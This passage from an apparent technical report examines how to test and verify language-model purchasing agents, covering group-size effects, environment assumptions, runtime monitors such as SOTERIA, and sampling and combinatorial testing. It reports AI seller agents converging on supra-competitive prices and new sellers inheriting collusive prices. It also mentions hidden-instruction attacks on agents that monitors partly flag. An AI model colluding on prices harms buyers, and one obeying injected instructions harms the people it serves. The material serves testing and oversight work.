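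### A harm that needs five sellers

These results depend on three conditions. First, there must be finitely many kinds of agent. Kouvaros and colleagues use one template for simplicity and note that their results extend to any finite number. Second, each agent must have finitely many states. Third, the system's behaviour may depend on the number of agents only in limited ways. Collective agents ignore how many others take an action, although the method could be extended to let them count up to some fixed number.

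The condition on numbers is easy to break by accident. Suppose the purchasing agent normally rejects any price more than 20% above last year's. The firm then adds an exception that makes the agent accept any price quoted by at least five sellers as the new market price. Five sellers can now overcharge the firm by agreeing to double their prices, but four can't, whatever they quote, because the exception never applies.

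A model checker could search everything four sellers can do and correctly find no failure, even though a failure is possible with five. The requirement "no seller ever receives more than 120% of last year's price" names only one seller, so counting names as in the 2013 theorem would suggest a cutoff of one. But the theorem doesn't apply here, because the agent's choice depends on how many sellers do the same thing.

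A tester who reads the exception in the code will know to include five sellers. If the agent's language model learned a similar exception in training, the tester can't find it by reading the code, and the threshold could always be one seller higher than the largest number tested.

### Which conditions do language-model partners break?

Language-model partners put all three conditions in doubt. Each combination of model, instructions and tools may be a different kind of agent, and newcomers can bring combinations that no tester has listed. The number of states is finite, since a model can read only a limited amount of text, but it is far too large to search. Language-model agents also respond to numbers.

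Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, measured this response by telling agents running on a small open model, Mistral 7B, how many of the accounts they followed had shared a political post, and asking whether they would share it too. When 2 out of 10 accounts had shared it, the probability that the agent would do so was at most 0.01. When 20 out of 100 had, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. A test with ten contacts would have suggested that the agent almost never shares a post that a fifth of its contacts have shared.

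The cutoff theorems are also limited to requirements about a few named agents, such as "no two trains are in the tunnel", but many harms that come from a crowd, such as a high average price, depend on all the agents at once.

### Do small groups predict large ones?

Without a cutoff theorem, testers can vary the number of agents and see what changes. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* with two to five sellers that set prices repeatedly, all running on the same version of the open model DeepSeek-R1. Each seller was instructed to maximise long-term profit. Sellers could see each other's past prices but could not exchange messages. Each group size had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds, and a run ended early if all prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds.

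| Sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price of $1.47 | Rounds until prices converged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | 208 |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | 542 |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | Did not converge |

A tester who stopped at three sellers would have expected prices to keep rising with the size of the group. They fell instead.

The $1.51 price for five sellers is less reassuring than the paper's benchmark makes it look. The paper compares every group with a competitive price of $1.47, which is right for two sellers, but more sellers should lower the competitive price. Under the paper's demand formula, with its other standard values unchanged, the competitive price for five sellers is about $1.31, which would make $1.51 about 15% too high. The $1.51 is also an average of the lowest price in each run's last round, so a typical seller may have charged more. The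 price still peaks at three sellers under either benchmark.

In other experiments, a group's size changed which outcome it reached. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), randomly paired agents from a group each chose one of two words. Both gained points if the words matched and lost points if they didn't. Agents remembered only their last five encounters, so each had just 1,365 possible memory states. The researchers measured how likely four language models were to choose each word in every memory state, then used these probabilities to simulate groups of any size with little compute.

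Larger groups were more predictable. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. But that size ranged from 2 agents for one combination of model and word pair to about 10,000 for another. Small groups could also favor a different word than larger ones. Given the words "straight" and "gay", a single Llama 3.1 agent preferred "straight", and the preference switched to "gay" only in groups of six or more.

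De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, found that large groups can instead fail to agree at all. Each of their agents saw the current opinion of every other agent and chose between two options with nothing to separate them. If *m* is the average opinion, from −1 to 1, the probability of choosing the first option roughly followed

*P*(*m*) = ½[1 + tanh(β*m*)],

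where β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. A group of *N* agents reaches agreement in a reasonable time only if β is above about (ln *N*)/2. This threshold rises as the group grows, while for most models β itself falls. The largest groups that could agree had about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. These are old models, and the limits tended to be higher for more capable ones, so the exact numbers probably don't apply to current agents. But a test with 20 Llama agents would have given no sign of the problem.

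Tests on single agents can sometimes predict what a large group will do. Baumann and Starnini measured *f*(*j*, *k*), the probability that an agent shares a post when *j* of its *k* contacts have shared it. They asked the model 200 times for each combination, at 147 different values of *k*. Since an agent gets a new chance to share whenever another contact does so, the probability that it has shared by the time *m* contacts have is

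1 − (1 − *f*(1, *k*)) × (1 − *f*(2, *k*)) × … × (1 − *f*(*m*, *k*)).

With these measurements, they closely predicted how posts would spread through networks of 1,000 language-model agents, including how many initial sharers a post needed to reach most of the network. They then tried to predict the spread using only the response of an agent with 155 contacts, the largest number they had measured. Applying that response by proportion led them to predict that every post would spread through the network from the smallest number of initial sharers, while applying it by count led them to predict that posts would hardly spread at all. The successful prediction was also for an easy case, because the agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers.

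What each agent can see may determine whether results carry over to larger groups. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) replaces language-model agents with simple formulas fitted to their answers. According to Itkin's theory, if all *N* agents react to the same overall figure, such as the inflation rate, the error in predicting the group shrinks as 1/√*N*. If agents react to their own neighbours, the error doesn't disappear as the group grows. Itkin acknowledges that part of the theory is a rule of thumb, but it fits the idea that a market where sellers bargain privately is harder to scale up than one with a single public price.

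The threshold for overturning a convention can also stabilize as a group grows. In *Indirect tipping* (2026), which studied language-model agents in simulated populations of 100 to 10,000, the committed minority needed to do this converged to a stable share of the population. A constant share still means a growing number of agents. If the share were 10%, for example, ten agents could tip a group of 100, but a group of 1,000 would require 100. Testers therefore have to vary both the number of hostile partners and the number of ordinary ones.

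Replacing partners can matter as much as adding them. In *Sticky Collusion* (2026), five markets with two language-model sellers ran for 30 periods, and the sellers began to collude in three of them. When the experimenters replaced one or both sellers with new agents, the newcomers opened with prices higher than a monopolist would charge. In a larger market with five buyers and five sellers, the experimenters erased the sellers' memories, but the sellers read the public record of past trades and kept charging the old price. Tests should therefore sometimes place a new agent in a market with a trading history, since it may behave differently there than in a market with an empty record.

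The firm can avoid part of the problem by limiting how many sellers its agent may contact for one order. With a limit of ten, testers can try every number from one to ten. But the limit doesn't control how many sellers are in the market or how they influence each other. Ten quotes from a market of three hundred sellers may differ greatly from ten quotes in a test with only ten sellers.

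## What may a tester assume about the environment, and what if the assumption is false?

An environment assumption is a stated restriction on what the environment may do. For example, a tester can remove the false alarm about a ledger with −1 payments by assuming that the environment never sends such a reply. Assumptions let testers prove properties that would fail in the most general environment, but the proof applies only where the assumption is true.

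### The assume-guarantee rule

Let *A* be the agent and *E* its real environment, as before. Write α for the assumption and φ for the requirement. Assume-guarantee reasoning combines two claims:

- ⟨α⟩ *A* ⟨φ⟩: in every environment that satisfies α, every run of the agent satisfies φ.
- *E* ⊨ α: the real environment satisfies α.

If both are true, then *A* ∥ *E* ⊨ φ, which means that the agent meets its requirement in its real environment.

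A model checker can prove the claim about the agent by connecting the agent to the most general environment that satisfies α. The result then also holds for *E*, by the same argument as before, provided that *E* satisfies α. The claim about the environment needs other evidence, such as a tool's source code, a supplier's written commitment or a record of past behaviour.

A stronger assumption allows fewer environments, which makes a claim about the agent easier to prove but makes it harder to show that the environment satisfies the assumption. If no environment could satisfy the assumption, a tester could prove anything about the agent. If the assumption is false, the agent may still behave well, but the proof gives no reason to expect it.

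### Generating an environment from written assumptions

Writing an environment model by hand is slow and error-prone. Tkachuk, Dwyer and Păsăreanu (2003), in *Automated Environment Generation for Software Model Checking*, automated much of the work for programs in the Java language. Their tool, the Bandera Environment Generator (BEG), checks one part of a program, called the unit, and replaces everything around it with simpler code:

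1. **Find the interface.** The tester names the classes that make up the unit. A class is a bundle of data and the operations on it. BEG then finds the outside classes that the unit refers to directly.
2. **Write the assumptions.** The tester describes which operations the environment may call, and in what order, with regular expressions. In this notation, a semicolon means "then", a vertical bar means "or", and a star means "any number of times". If the tester leaves out an input, it can take any possible value. Without any assumptions, BEG lets the environment make any sequence of calls.
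3. **Generate the active callers, or drivers.** These run by themselves and call the unit. BEG turns each regular expression into code that makes an arbitrary choice wherever the expression leaves one open.
4. **Generate the passive stand-ins, or stubs.** These respond only when called. BEG analyses the real code to find which of the unit's data it could change, and writes a stub that may or may not make each change.

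For the purchasing agent, a seller that can start an exchange would need a driver, while a currency converter would need only a stub.

Tkachuk and colleagues illustrate the method with a publish-subscribe example. A "subject" keeps a list of "watchers" and must notify only those registered when its state changes. They assume one subject, two watchers and two threads, which are sequences of operations that run at the same time. The first thread follows the expression (changeState)\*, so it changes the subject's state any number of times. The second follows (add | delete)\*, so it registers and removes watchers in any order. The code that stores the list is outside the unit, so BEG replaces it with stubs. One stub returns an arbitrary watcher whenever the subject fetches the next one on the list.

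Both the threads and the stub can affect the test result. In the example code, the subject copies its list of watchers and then notifies every watcher on the copy. If the second thread removes a watcher between those two steps, the subject notifies a watcher that is no longer registered. A tester who assumed a single thread would miss this real fault. The stub can instead cause a false alarm, because it may return a watcher that never registered, which the real list would not do.

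The researchers also applied BEG to an autopilot simulator of more than 3,600 lines of code, used to train pilots at NASA. They wanted to know whether the autopilot could enter a mode the pilot would not expect. Their assumption described a sequence of clicks, such as raising the target altitude one to ten times before pulling a knob. The checker found a short sequence that led to an unexpected mode. An earlier attempt to build the environment by hand had taken about six months and produced a model that did not match the real code. BEG took less than four minutes, not counting the time to write the assumptions.

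In a second case study, the checker found a deadlock in a framework for running simulations in parallel. More than ten substantial applications had used the framework without anyone discovering the deadlock.

BEG also has built-in assumptions that code in the environment does not run forever, block indefinitely or acquire locks. These would exclude a payment service that never replies.

### How an assumption can hide a double payment

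The four-state purchasing agent described earlier resends its payment request after a timeout, so it can pay twice. A tester might assume that the payment service never times out, perhaps because the mock service used in development always replies.

From Waiting, the agent can now move only to Paid or Cancelled. It never returns to Ready, so it never sends a second request. The checker finds six reachable states, none with more than one payment, and correctly reports that the requirement holds under the assumption. But the fault remains, and the first time a real reply goes missing, the firm may pay twice.

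The tester can look for this kind of mistake by listing which of the agent's steps the search never reached. Here the list would include the retry after a timeout. The developers presumably added the retry for a reason, so the tester should check whether the assumption has excluded the situation the retry was meant to handle.

A weaker assumption is that a timeout always means the service has not taken the money and will not take it later. The search then includes timeouts, and the requirement still holds because a retry is safe. This assumption is false when a payment succeeds but its confirmation gets lost. The firm could instead assume that the service makes at most one payment per order, however many requests it receives. This is close to the requirement itself, but the firm can ask its payment provider to promise it.

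### Finding assumptions that are no stronger than necessary

Some requirements cannot be met without an assumption about the environment. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) gives an example from hardware design. A component receives "request" and "cancel" signals and can send a "grant". It must eventually grant every request, but it must not send a grant immediately after a cancel or another grant. If the environment sends a cancel at every step, the component can never grant anything.

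One solution is to assume that the environment never sends a cancel, but a component designed on that basis could ignore cancels completely. A weaker assumption is that every request is followed by some later step without a cancel. An even weaker one requires such a step only if the component has not yet granted the request. Chatterjee and colleagues show that there is sometimes no single weakest assumption that works.

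The algorithm treats the problem as a game between the system and its environment. It first removes as few of the environment's moves as possible, which gives a safety assumption. It then selects some of the remaining moves and adds a liveness assumption that the environment will make each of them infinitely often if it has infinitely many chances. Finding the smallest selection is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. But for simpler kinds of requirement, the algorithm can quickly find a selection from which no move can be dropped. The environment must also be able to satisfy the assumption whatever the system does. Otherwise, a system could meet its specification by forcing the environment to break the assumption.

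This method needs only the requirement, so a tester can use it before the agent exists. For example, if the purchasing agent had to complete every order, the firm would have to assume that some seller eventually keeps an offer open long enough for the agent to accept it.

In *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions*, Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues (2021) learn the assumption for an existing component from test results. Their tool runs control software on many inputs and records which runs pass. It then uses genetic programming to find a formula that separates passing inputs from failing ones, repeatedly changing and combining candidate formulas and keeping the best. A model checker tries to prove that the component meets its requirement on every input that satisfies the formula. If the proof fails, the tool keeps searching until it succeeds or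 runs out of time.

In a test on 32 combinations of a requirement and a type of input signal, genetic programming found a provable assumption for 31. Decision trees, which could only compare single inputs with constants, found one for 26, and random search found one for 22. The assumptions from genetic programming were also 20% more informative than those from decision trees and 8% more informative than those from random search, meaning that they excluded fewer inputs unnecessarily.

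Gaaloul and colleagues' test cases included the software that controls a small satellite's orientation. It failed a requirement when checked alone, because the checker gave it inputs that the rest of the satellite would never produce. Engineers had written an assumption that combined ten terms. When the researchers set their tool to favour informative assumptions, it produced formulas close to the engineers' version, but without a proof. When they required a proof, it found a simpler assumption in about six hours.

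Even with a proof, a learned assumption shows only which inputs the component works for. Someone still has to check that the rest of the satellite supplies only those inputs. For a language-model agent, a tester could learn a formula from passed and failed runs in the same way, but could not confirm it with a model checker, so the claim about the agent would be uncertain too.

Experts also may not know which situations to exclude. *Environment Modeling During Model Checking of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Chen and Jiang, 2021) addresses this with a tree of environment models. Experts supply specific models as the leaves, and the method creates broader ones above them by widening time limits, removing conditions and merging similar models. The checker begins with the broadest model at the root. If the system passes, it is safe in every environment the root covers. If it fails, the checker moves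 down the tree to find the most specific models in which the failure still occurs.

Chen and Jiang's example is a faulty self-driving car that crosses a junction whenever its light is green. The experts' models contained one pedestrian who obeyed the lights and took one to four seconds to cross, and another who might cross on red. The checker found the expected collision with the second pedestrian. It also found a collision in a broader model that allowed the law-abiding pedestrian up to ten seconds. In that run, the pedestrian began on green and was still on the road when the car's light turned green. Neither of the experts' models covered this failure, so Chen and Jiang added a slow pedestrian as a new model. The method currently requires all the experts' models to have the same structure, so it can discover a slower pedestrian but not a road user who follows a different sequence of actions.

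Environment models can also be built from recordings of real runs. In *From Model Checking to Runtime Verification and Back*, Kejstová, Ročkai and Barnat (2018) run a program once on a real operating system and record the replies to its requests. A model checker then uses these replies as the environment while it searches other possible runs, such as ones where parallel parts of the program act in a different order. The replies are realistic, but a recording made while the payment service was working would contain no timeouts. Kejstová and colleagues warn that a very detailed model can be too rigid for this reason, and that a coarser one can sometimes expose unwarranted assumptions.

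### Turning assumptions into checks during use

A tester who cannot prove that the environment satisfies an assumption can run a program that checks for violations while the agent works. For example, if the tester assumes that sellers never change a price after the agent accepts it, the program can compare the invoice with the accepted offer. If they differ, any proof that relied on the assumption no longer applies, and the program can stop the agent or pass the order to a person.

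An assumption can work as a check only if the program has access to the relevant facts, such as the entries in the ledger. Liveness assumptions also need a deadline, as liveness requirements do. Some checks detect a problem only after the harm has occurred, so the firm needs to put a check before any action it cannot reverse.

A tester can write assumptions about an agent's tools as contracts. Each contract has a precondition, which must be true before the agent calls the tool, and a postcondition, which the tool is supposed to make true afterwards. In an example from *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a payment tool requires a positive amount and a valid payment method, and returns a confirmation number. The SOTERIA system also uses rules about sequences of calls. Under one such rule, an airline agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger has not flown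 any part of it.

A language model drafts the contracts and rules from tool descriptions and policy documents, and people then correct them. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 24, 33 and 41 rules and contracts in total. SOTERIA uses them at three points:

1. Before the agent acts, a language model writes a plan with explicit branches. A program verifier checks that every call satisfies its precondition, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path follows the rules. If a check fails, the language model revises the plan.
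2. Before each call, a monitor checks the actual inputs and the history of the run. It blocks any call that would break a contract or rule, and the agent can use the plan to find another way forward.
3. After each call, the monitor checks the postcondition. If the result violates it, SOTERIA aborts the run, because the verified plan relied on a false description of the tool.

He et al. tested SOTERIA with four language models on 207 tasks. No run violated a rule or contract, while no other method avoided violations on more than 93% of tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, the agent completed 88.0% of airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56.0% for the best alternative. On retail tasks, the figures were 90.4% and 46.5%.

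The monitor blocks violations of the same rules that the researchers used for scoring, which partly explains the perfect compliance score. They also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. The rise in completed tasks is stronger evidence that the plans helped. Verified plans alone did not keep the agents within the rules. When the researchers removed the monitor but kept the plans, compliance on airline tasks fell to 80% for GPT-5.4-mini and 58% for Gemini 3 Flash.

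He et al. conclude that agents need not trade usefulness for safety, but results on the third benchmark, which involved long tasks with files and documents, give some reason for doubt. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of these tasks without safeguards and 18.6% with SOTERIA. However, it completed more tasks without a violation when using SOTERIA, since only 11.6% of its runs without safeguards were both successful and compliant.

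The approach depends on the contracts being accurate. If the purchasing agent's payment tool timed out, it would return no confirmation number and so break its postcondition. Aborting the run would prevent a second payment, but the firm still wouldn't know whether the first had gone through. A tool that returned a plausible confirmation number without paying would pass the check. Contracts can also become outdated when the tools change.

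### Tools without a contract

An agent that finds a tool during a run may have no contract for it, but a check can still apply general rules based on what the tool appears to do. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested five such rules. Each requires approval before one kind of risky action: deleting or cancelling something, disabling a protection, committing money, sending data outside, or changing a device or setting. A program classifies each tool by looking for words such as "delete", "transfer" or "send" in its name.

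The researchers applied these rules to recorded runs from existing benchmarks, without running any agents. In one benchmark, attackers hid instructions in material the agents read. The rules flagged 70.1% of runs in which such an attack succeeded, but also 29.3% of ordinary runs. In banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of ordinary runs.

The main problem was that the recordings contained no approvals, so the rules flagged every risky type of action, including legitimate payments. Kekatos and colleagues consider the current rules more suitable for choosing runs for human review than for blocking actions automatically. They propose recording twelve fields for each run so that future checks can draw on more information.

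Classifying tools by name is also unreliable. The first version of the program treated the letters "ack" as a sign of approval, so it mistook tools for the messaging service Slack for approval tools. Conversely, a word list for a purchasing agent that contained only "pay" and "transfer" would miss a payment tool called "settle".

Instead of relying on a tool's name, the firm can treat an unknown tool's result as untrusted data that may take any value, as model checkers often do with functions whose code they don't have. It can also keep the tool behind the payment gate and away from private files, or require approval before the agent first uses it. These precautions limit the harm without requiring the firm to predict what the tool does, but they also reduce how useful a new tool can be.

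### Can a model of the world support a guarantee?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a much more ambitious use of environment models, in which AI systems in safety-critical roles would come with a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee is built from three parts: a world model that describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the model. The proof could also set an upper limit on the probability of harm.

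They rank approaches to world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data and the system |
| 1 | A learned simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | Learned models of cause and effect, tested against models that people have made |
| 3 | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited |
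| 4 | Models formally proved to be consistent with the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

Level 5 resembles the most general environment. A system can combine levels, for example by using a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of society. People are especially hard to predict, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling each person with a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to cover all of them.

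Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. One is that the guarantee can account for the model's uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, and the system provably meets its specification within the model, then it should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)*ⁿ*. If ε is 0.1%, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. The calculation also needs a trustworthy upper limit for ε, which is hard to get when new kinds of partners and tools keep appearing.

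They also argue that an AI system could cause a catastrophe only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, and that this ability would show that sufficiently accurate models of the world are possible. This may be true of the scenarios they have in mind, but ordinary failures don't require complicated plans or accurate models. For example, the purchasing agent can pay twice without understanding anything about payment services.

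They also reply that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that a formal model at least makes those beliefs explicit. That is a good reason to write assumptions down, but it does not show that anyone can write accurate ones for an open environment.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) argues that a model of the environment can be a sound over-approximation, which allows everything that can really happen and possibly more. For example, a model can correctly limit a temperature to below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. In a comment on the post, the software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that such models could be both sound and informative enough to be useful. He thinks the approach suits closed, well-understood domains, and objects that its advocates cite those domains to show that it is feasible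 but cite general-purpose AI to show that it is needed. Another commenter asked how anyone could construct a sound model of human psychology.

Hatfield-Dodds also supports monitoring AI systems for anomalies, but says that this would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That objection works against an unconditional guarantee, but if the guarantee is conditional, monitoring can reveal that the model's assumptions no longer hold. Ammann proposes using monitoring in this way and switching to a trusted backup system when something unexpected happens. One commenter who works on the approach pointed out that the word "guaranteed" may encourage the unconditional reading. Agustin Martinez Suñe answers the charge that advocates promise a failure rate of zero by noting that a specification can allow a stated probability of harm.

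Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the original proposal, replied to Hatfield-Dodds that engineers can design systems that need only a simple model. In one of his examples, a machine that makes DNA would accept only sequences from an approved list. Nobody would have to model how every possible sequence affects the human body, although experts would still have to decide which sequences to approve.

The payment gate is a small design of this kind. The proof of its spending limit assumes that sellers may write anything, so it covers whatever a human or machine might write to persuade the agent. This model of sellers is too permissive to prove that the agent gets a fair price. A narrower model might support that proof, but someone would then have to show that real sellers fit it. The disagreement is therefore largely about how many important requirements can be proved under a permissive model, as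 the spending limit can, and how many need a narrower one, as the fair price does.

Learning the model from data does not remove the difficulty. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions alone do not establish safety, because errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or later updates. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that agents continually compare their world model with the real environment and adjust their confidence in each proof. For example, a warehouse robot might discover a shortcut and predict from its model that the route is safe. If the robot had rarely used that route, the verifier would mark it as uncertified, because it might have forklift traffic the robot had never seen. The paper is a research agenda, and Delgrange has not yet tested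 the combined system.

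## How is a small set of representative environments chosen?

The firm can't prove that the agent will meet a requirement such as paying a fair price, so it has to run the real agent and see what it pays. Because runs are expensive, it can afford only a limited number of environments. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) reports that testing one agent on 50 software-repair tasks has a median cost of $163 and a maximum of $1,600. The right choice of environments depends on whether the firm wants to estimate how often the agent will fail or to find as many faults as possible.

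### Weighting tests by expected use

A usage profile lists the kinds of situation an agent will meet in use, with an estimated frequency for each. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, described a systematic way to build such profiles and used them to divide development effort among a program's functions according to how much people use each one. Testers can also draw tests at random from the profile. In a lecture on software reliability, Briand (2010) justifies this by noting that test results support claims about reliability in the field only if the test conditions are similar to field conditions.

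Random draws include few rare situations. If something goes wrong with a seller or a payment in 5% of orders, a random sample of 150 orders will contain only seven or eight of these. Stratified sampling avoids this problem. The tester fixes the number of tests for each class in advance, draws tests at random within each class, and then weights the results by how common the class is. If class *h* makes up a share *w*ₕ of use and the agent fails *f*ₕ of its *n*ₕ tests, then

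estimated failure rate = Σ *w*ₕ × *f*ₕ / *n*ₕ.

Here is the calculation for the purchasing agent, with 50 tests in each class:

| Class of order | Share of use | Failures in 50 tests | Failure rate in class | Share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes through normally | 0.80 | 0 | 0% | 0.0% |
| Needs a manager's approval | 0.15 | 1 | 2% | 0.3% |
| A seller or the payment service fails | 0.05 | 5 | 10% | 0.5% |

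The estimated failure rate is 0.8%. Without weights, the estimate would be 6 out of 150, or 4%, because a third of the tests come from a class that makes up only 5% of orders.

Most of the uncertainty comes from normal orders, the class with no failures. An agent that fails 2% of normal orders would pass all 50 tests 36% of the time, and those failures alone would raise the overall rate from 0.8% to 2.4%. If the firm instead divided the 150 tests in proportion to use, 120 would be normal orders, and such an agent would pass them all only 9% of the time. But only seven or eight tests would then cover orders where something fails, and an agent that fails a tenth of those orders would pass eight such tests 43% of the time.

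### What logs supply and what they miss

The obvious source of classes and weights is a log of past orders. The firm can sort orders by whatever the log records, such as the amount, the number of offers, and any errors or approvals, and count how many fall into each class. If the counts change, it can update the estimated failure rate without running the agent again. For example, if new logs show that something fails in 15% of orders and that only 70% go through normally, the same test results give a failure rate of 1.8%.

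"Place an order" is too coarse to be a class of situations, since the same operation can involve one seller or ten, and a current or outdated ledger. But designers working from a log can only separate situations by the fields it contains. A log may include every price a seller quoted but not the lowest price that seller would have accepted.

Logs also depend on who did the buying. Before launch, the only records describe human buyers, whom sellers may treat differently from an agent. After launch, staff may keep the awkward orders for themselves, so the log will contain easier orders than the firm eventually wants the agent to handle. An agent that never bargains leaves no record of how sellers respond to bargaining. No log contains partners or tools that have yet to appear, although statistical methods can estimate how often new ones will appear.

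Even for situations in the log, the tester has to build an environment that resembles them. Li and colleagues, who surveyed agent environments, conclude that researchers have good methods for checking that an environment works correctly but have done much less work on evaluating its diversity or how closely it matches the real setting.

### When can one test stand for a whole class?

A stratified estimate doesn't require the orders in a class to be alike, because random draws average out the differences. A tester who runs only one environment per class needs the agent to behave the same way throughout the class, which is a much stronger condition. Testers call such a class an equivalence class.

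For some programs, this condition can be proved. *Domain Partitioning for Open Reactive Systems* (Stoller, 2001) describes an analysis of Java programs that receive calls from an environment. It treats the program as a function *f* whose input is the program's current state and the values the environment sends, and whose output is the new state and the value the program returns. The analysis traces how the code uses its inputs in branches, return statements and updates to stored data. It then divides the inputs into classes so that *f*(*x*) = *f*(*y*) whenever *x* and *y* are in the same class. A generated environment needs to send only one input from each class to produce every possible output.

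One of Stoller's examples is a procedure that receives a block of data with a digital signature. It returns the length of the data if the signature is valid and nothing otherwise. All inputs with invalid signatures lead to the same result, so one of them can represent the rest. Two inputs with valid signatures are equivalent only if their data have the same length.

Unlike the closing algorithm of Colby and colleagues, this analysis keeps the environment's values, so it can check more requirements but takes more computation. Because no algorithm can find the exact classes for every program, the analysis sometimes splits a class unnecessarily, which adds redundant tests but doesn't miss any behaviour. The method needs hand-written descriptions of some standard software components, and Stoller was only starting to implement it when the paper appeared.

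The payment gate is simple enough for this kind of reasoning. If its code uses the amount only to compare it with 5,000 euros, then 12 euros and 4,000 euros must lead to the same decision. The language model behind the purchasing agent has no such comparison for an analyst to read, so it is only a hypothesis that the model behaves the same way for all inputs in a class. *RetryBench* showed that rewording the description of one irrelevant key changed how often a model retried correctly.

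A tester can run several members of a class to look for evidence against the hypothesis that any one of them can represent it. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-repair tasks. Among tasks from the web framework Django whose descriptions contained no error trace or exception name, Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed 9 of the 59 shortest tasks and 7 of the 14 longest. A tester who ignored length would have put all of these tasks in one class, and no single task could have represented it. Further runs can show that a class needs splitting, but they can't prove that it doesn't.

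### Covering combinations of conditions

Some failures need several conditions at once. Suppose the purchasing agent checks the ledger after a timeout and gives a slow ledger time to catch up, unless the order is urgent. It will then pay twice only if the payment reply gets lost, the ledger is slow and the order is urgent. Three conditions with two values each have eight combinations, but four tests are enough to include every pair of values:

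| Test | Payment reply | Ledger | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arrives | Immediate | Ordinary |
| 2 | Arrives | Slow | Urgent |
| 3 | Lost | Immediate | Urgent |
| 4 | Lost | Slow | Ordinary |

These four tests form a covering array, a set of tests in which every combination of values of any *t* conditions occurs at least once (here *t* is 2). They will expose any fault that one or two of the three conditions always trigger. The agent passes all four but still pays twice when all three conditions coincide.

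The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with four values each have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Covering every pair of values from different conditions takes at least 16 tests, because any two conditions have 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values and each test contains only one of them.

Sixteen tests are too few to cover every pair of values for ten conditions with four values each. Each pair would have to occur exactly once, so any two tests could share at most one value. Each value would occur in four tests, so a given test would share each of its ten values with three others. These would have to be 30 different tests, but only 15 others exist. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, estimate that practical arrays may need two to three times the theoretical minimum number of tests. They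 mention a tool that covered all pairs for 20 conditions of ten values each in 180 tests, where the theoretical minimum would be 100.

Suppose a tool produces 30 tests for the ten conditions. Any three conditions have 4³ = 64 combinations of values, and each test covers exactly one of them. The 30 tests therefore leave at least 34 of the 64 untried. Covering every combination for any three conditions would take at least 64 tests.

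Kuhn et al. (2013) suggest measuring the same kind of coverage for test sets not designed as covering arrays. In this example, thirty tests chosen at random would contain, on average, about 86% of the pairs and 38% of the combinations of three. So the main benefit of a covering array is the guarantee that no pair is missing.

That certainty depends on how the tester defines the conditions, as *M³-Test* (2026) points out for models that answer questions about images. For the purchasing agent, a tester might define "payment problem" as one condition with 16 values (four kinds of problem, each with four possible delays) and "seller problem" as another with 16. Covering all pairs of values then takes 256 tests. If the tester instead splits each condition into kind and delay, there are four conditions with four values each, and 16 tests can cover all pairs. But those 16 tests no longer combine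 every payment problem with every seller problem.

A tester who uses a covering array also assumes that a fault shows up whenever its conditions occur. A language-model agent may fail in only one run out of five under identical conditions, so the tester has to repeat each test.

### How many conditions does a failure need?

Covering pairs would be enough if failures never depended on more than two conditions. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and NASA looked for evidence in records of real software failures. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo describe three sets of records:

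- **Medical devices.** Of 342 recalls of devices with faulty software, 109 had enough detail for the researchers to tell what triggered the failure. Testing all pairs of settings would have detected 97% of these faults, and the most complex needed four conditions.
- **Web software.** In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of failures, and none needed more than six.
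- **A NASA data system.** The researchers analysed 329 error reports from its development. According to Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a single condition triggered 67% of the failures, at most two triggered 93%, and at most three triggered 98%.

NIST's *Our Research Program* now refers to thousands of failure reports in which all or nearly all failures involved no more than six variables. Testing pairs of variables is therefore a good start but often not enough. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei warn that testing pairs alone may miss 10% to 40% of faults, or more. One medical device failed only when four particular conditions occurred together, including that exactly 31 days had passed (Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues, 2009).

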